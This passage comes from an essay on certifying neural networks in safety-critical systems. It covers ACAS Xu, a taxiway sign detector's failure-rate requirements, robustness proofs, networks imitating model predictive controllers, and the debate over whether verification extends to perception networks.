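Here x and y give the position, θ is the heading, v is the constant speed, u is the turn that the network commands, and the primes mark values one step later. The intruder holds its course. A program can use these equations to work out where a series of advisories leads. Engineers could prove that a network agrees with its reference without them, but not that the aircraft stay apart. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) makes the same point about controllers in general: a network that imitates a safe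 controller with small errors may still break the system's limits or fail to settle. The equations for aircraft are crude but usable. A self-driving car would need comparable equations for pedestrians and other drivers.

### Recognising a No Entry sign

Pai works through an example without a reference, a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A camera supplies images, a network decides whether each one contains the sign, and a further step confirms the detection if the network finds the sign in enough images. No formula defines which arrays of pixels show a No Entry sign, so nobody can write the requirement as a condition on inputs and outputs. The requirement instead limits how often the system may fail.

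The limit comes from a safety assessment. Pilots are also watching for signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, for which the regulations allow a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces a system failure back to failures of its parts, assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

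The next step turns this into a requirement on single images. The system considers 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.1 this gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, comfortably within the limit. It reaches the limit at about p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which means that a network can overlook the sign in one image out of ten and still meet its requirement.

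Engineers can only estimate that rate from a sample. To be 99.9% sure that the estimate is within ε of the true rate, they need at least

n = ln(2 / 0.001) / (2ε²)

independent images that represent real operations. With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, that makes 26,393 images.

The calculation is clear and useful, but it depends heavily on the images being independent. Twelve images of one sign come from the same camera within a few seconds, and glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network detects the sign in either all 12 images or none, a network that misses 10% of images would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but answers that the assumption only serves to set the requirements and that the tests must use realistic sequences. That is fair, but passing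 the single-image test then proves little about the system. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the limit of one missed sign in 5,000, engineers would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss.

Someone also has to label what each test image shows. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how this is done for a runway detector that is allowed to fail on at most one approach in 10,000. Outside firms follow precise instructions to draw the visible edges of the runway on each image, and a quality check covers a random sample of each batch. This procedure is sensible, but people can still make mistakes. If one label in a thousand were wrong (an invented figure), a test based on those labels could not reliably measure error rates much below one in a thousand.

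*Runway Sign Classifier* goes further and treats the sets of images as the high-level requirements. Written requirements then specify that the images must come from three named airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, with three ranges each for the distance to the sign, the height of the camera and its sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, which a reviewer can check one by one. But the list only specifies which images to collect, not what makes something in an image a sign.

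The same project also partly makes up for the missing reference by running two networks of different designs, trained on images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or its position. To compare positions, it divides the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and requires at least 0.32. The engineers chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so it reflects how often the networks agree rather than how often they are right. An ACAS Xu safety net replaces a wrong answer with the right one, but this monitor accepts a wrong answer if both networks make the same mistake, and the system gives no answer if they disagree.

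### Robust around what?

Many published proofs about image networks concern local robustness. As with ACAS Xu, such a proof shows that the network's answer stays the same under small changes, but not that the answer is right. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a handwritten 6. They allowed changes to the features that the network's early layers extract from the image, rather than to the pixels. With changes of up to 0.2 in each feature, Reluplex proved that the answer was always 6. At 0.3 it found a counterexample that the network classified as a 5, and at 0.5 it also found one classified as an 8.

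The network classified 94.98% of the 10,000 test images correctly, so it was wrong about roughly 500. A robustness proof around one of those 500 would show that the network gives the same wrong answer to every similar image.

Researchers avoid this by starting from images that the network already classifies correctly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does so for a network that classifies images by whether a runway is visible. A homography describes how a picture of a flat surface changes when the camera moves, so these changes have a physical meaning that pixel bounds lack. But the correct answer for the starting image still comes from a label. The researchers had to shrink the images to 32 by 32 pixels to suit current solvers. They labeled an image as showing a runway if the runway filled more than 25 pixels, and as not showing one if it filled less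 than one pixel. They left out everything in between, although an aircraft on approach has to pass through that range and the right answer is least obvious there.

The proofs also cover very little of the input space. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image may vary by a tenth of the brightness range in either direction, the region takes up about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ of all possible images. Property 5, one of the narrowest of the ten ACAS Xu properties, covered six billionths of its network's input space. The comparison exaggerates the gap because most possible images are noise, but nobody can say by how much without first describing which images are not.

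### Networks that imitate a slower controller

Some other networks have a full reference. Those most similar to the ACAS Xu networks imitate model predictive control, a common way to run chemical plants, power systems and vehicles. At every time step, the controller uses a model of the system to plan the best series of actions over a short period, then carries out only the first. This planning can be too slow for a small processor, so engineers train a network to output the first action directly. The original controller serves as the reference, and it has an advantage over a table because engineers can run it for any state, not only for grid points.

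Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, verified such a network for the very simple task of bringing a moving object to rest at a target by pushing it forwards or backwards. The state is a position and a speed, and the strongest push has size 1. The exact controller is piecewise linear, with 115 pieces. The network has three hidden layers of eight nodes and only 177 weights and biases.

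Both functions are piecewise linear, so an optimiser can bound the difference between them over the whole region without sampling. Li and You had trained the network on a slightly weakened version of the controller, so that small errors could never make the network push harder than the limit. The network was within 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ of that version everywhere, and therefore within 9.05 × 10⁻⁴ of the original. Their theory allows errors of up to 7.79 × 10⁻³, so the object always ends up in a small set of states around the target, covering 1% of the region's area. In 60 simulated runs, it reached that set within nine steps.

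This result covers every real-valued state in the region and guarantees what happens over time. Nobody has a comparable result for the full ACAS Xu networks. But the example is tiny, and there is little reason to use the network on a computer that can store 115 linear pieces.

The second example in the same paper, a chain of masses with 12 state variables, is harder. Working out the exact pieces is impractical, so Li and You tested their networks on 300,000 sampled states. Their preferred design met its error limit in 99.9% of the samples for one target and 99.4% for a stricter one, which are good results but again describe only the sampled states.

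Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, handled a network with four inputs by allowing for its errors in advance. The network controls a simulated chemical reactor. Its inputs are the concentrations of four substances, and its output is the concentration of one of them in the feed. They first designed a slow controller that keeps the reactor within its limits even if the controller's output is wrong by up to 0.05. They then needed a network that never differs from the controller by more than 0.05.

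Their argument for the states between the training points is short. Suppose the controller's output changes by at most L₁ per unit of change in the state, and the network's by at most L₂. If the two differ by at most ε₀ at a training point, then at a distance d from that point they differ by at most

ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂) · d

With ε₀ = 0.01, L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5, the difference stays below 0.05 if every state is within 0.006 of a training point. Covering the region this densely took 6,417,883 points. The largest error at any of these points was 0.0014, well below the 0.01 allowed. The network ran about 35 times faster than the controller.

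This deals with the gap between grid points without rounding. It works because the output is a quantity, so a nearly right answer is good enough. An ACAS Xu advisory can jump from a left turn to a right turn between neighbouring states, and no value of L₁ would allow for such a jump. The network also uses GELU, a smooth function, instead of ReLU, which shows that a proof of this kind doesn't need a piecewise-linear network.

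The guarantee depends on an estimate of L₁, which Alsmeier and colleagues made by measuring the controller's slope at 10,000 states. If the controller is steeper somewhere else, the bound may not hold there. The method is also limited to a few inputs, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With eight inputs and the same spacing, it would need roughly the square of 6.4 million, or 4 × 10¹³ points. The slow controller takes about 21 milliseconds per point, so a single processor would need about 27,000 years.

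Even when a reference exists, developers may not check the network against all of it. The Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes also replaces a slower calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what Collins first submitted to the FAA: a description of the network and its domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. They don't list a proof. Leaving one out may be reasonable for a low-risk function, but it suggests that developers won't routinely verify networks in full just because they can.

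Kresse and colleagues repaired other small controllers, for cruise control and spacecraft docking, without a reference table of right answers. They could do this because they had equations of motion and a definition of the states to avoid. Where the surroundings are simple enough to model, "never enter these states" is a complete safety requirement, and engineers don't need to know the best action in every state. A good model can therefore partly make up for a missing reference, but it can't do so for a network that recognises signs, because equations of motion don't describe a missed sign.

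### Will the approach spread?

Optimists can point out that solvers now settle in seconds some ACAS Xu properties that used to take a day or more. If proofs become quick, developers can check many more properties, including ones that cover only part of a network's task.

Partial properties can be useful even when a network's input comes from a camera. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, includes an example called TaxiNet, in which a network uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline (p) and its heading (θ). A formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft starts five metres off the centreline and must come within one metre of it with a probability of at least 90%. This requirement concerns only the aircraft's position, so nobody has to define what a centreline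 looks like in pixels. The check needed only 381 samples, by the same formula that gave Pai 26,393, because it tolerates an error of 0.1 instead of 0.012. The system failed the check, which the paper attributes to corrupted images.

A more ambitious approach builds the missing specification from a simulator or another network. A generative model can turn a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position and heading, into an image of what its camera would see. Engineers can connect this model to the vision network and treat the pair as one network. The pair has much of what ACAS Xu had, because its few inputs have physical meaning and the right answer for each image is the position that produced it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) applies generative models to estimating position and orientation from images. It cites an earlier paper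 on verifying image-based controllers in this way, co-written by Kochenderfer, who also worked on ACAS X.

Sceptics answer that the difficulty lies mainly in defining the requirements, not in the speed of the proofs. A solver can use "the intruder is within 400 feet" directly because it has an exact definition in terms of the network's inputs, but "this image shows a runway" has no such definition. A generative model supplies one only for the images it can produce, so the proof doesn't cover fog, glare or a damaged sign if the model's developers did not include them. Engineers then have to show that the model is faithful to the real world, which they can do only by comparing it with samples of real images.

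Belcaid and colleagues also doubt how far the ACAS Xu work applies elsewhere. They call it a "very specific problem with a narrow operational domain", with only five numbers as input. One of them, Claire Pagetti, had helped to develop the ACAS Xu safety net. The requirements for their own drone detector are rates: at least 90% accuracy in the two nearer areas, at least 80% in the farthest, and false alarms below 20%.

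The sceptics have the better argument about recognition, because a faster solver can prove more statements about an image network but can't determine which statements amount to "recognises runways". The optimists are right that checking partial properties finds real faults, as it did with property 8 for ACAS Xu, but a system can pass any number of these checks and still fail in a way nobody thought to check.

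Their disagreement concerns only networks used for perception. Networks that replace a calculation already have a reference, and the results for predictive controllers suggest that verification will spread among these networks, at least for systems with few inputs. ACAS Xu belongs to this group only because its designers had other parts of the system turn the sensor signals into a distance, a direction and a heading before the network receives them. The aircraft's sensors may still misjudge where an intruder is or miss it altogether.

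Engineers can divide other systems in the same way. In TaxiNet, everything after the camera network depends on the two numbers that network outputs. If a more complicated controller replaced the steering formula, engineers could train a small network to imitate it and verify that network as thoroughly as an HCAS one. They would still have to test the camera network on labelled images and measure its error rates. How much the division helps therefore depends on how much of the risk lies outside the camera network. In a system that warns of No Entry signs, nearly all of the risk lies in recognising the sign, so dividing the system would help little.
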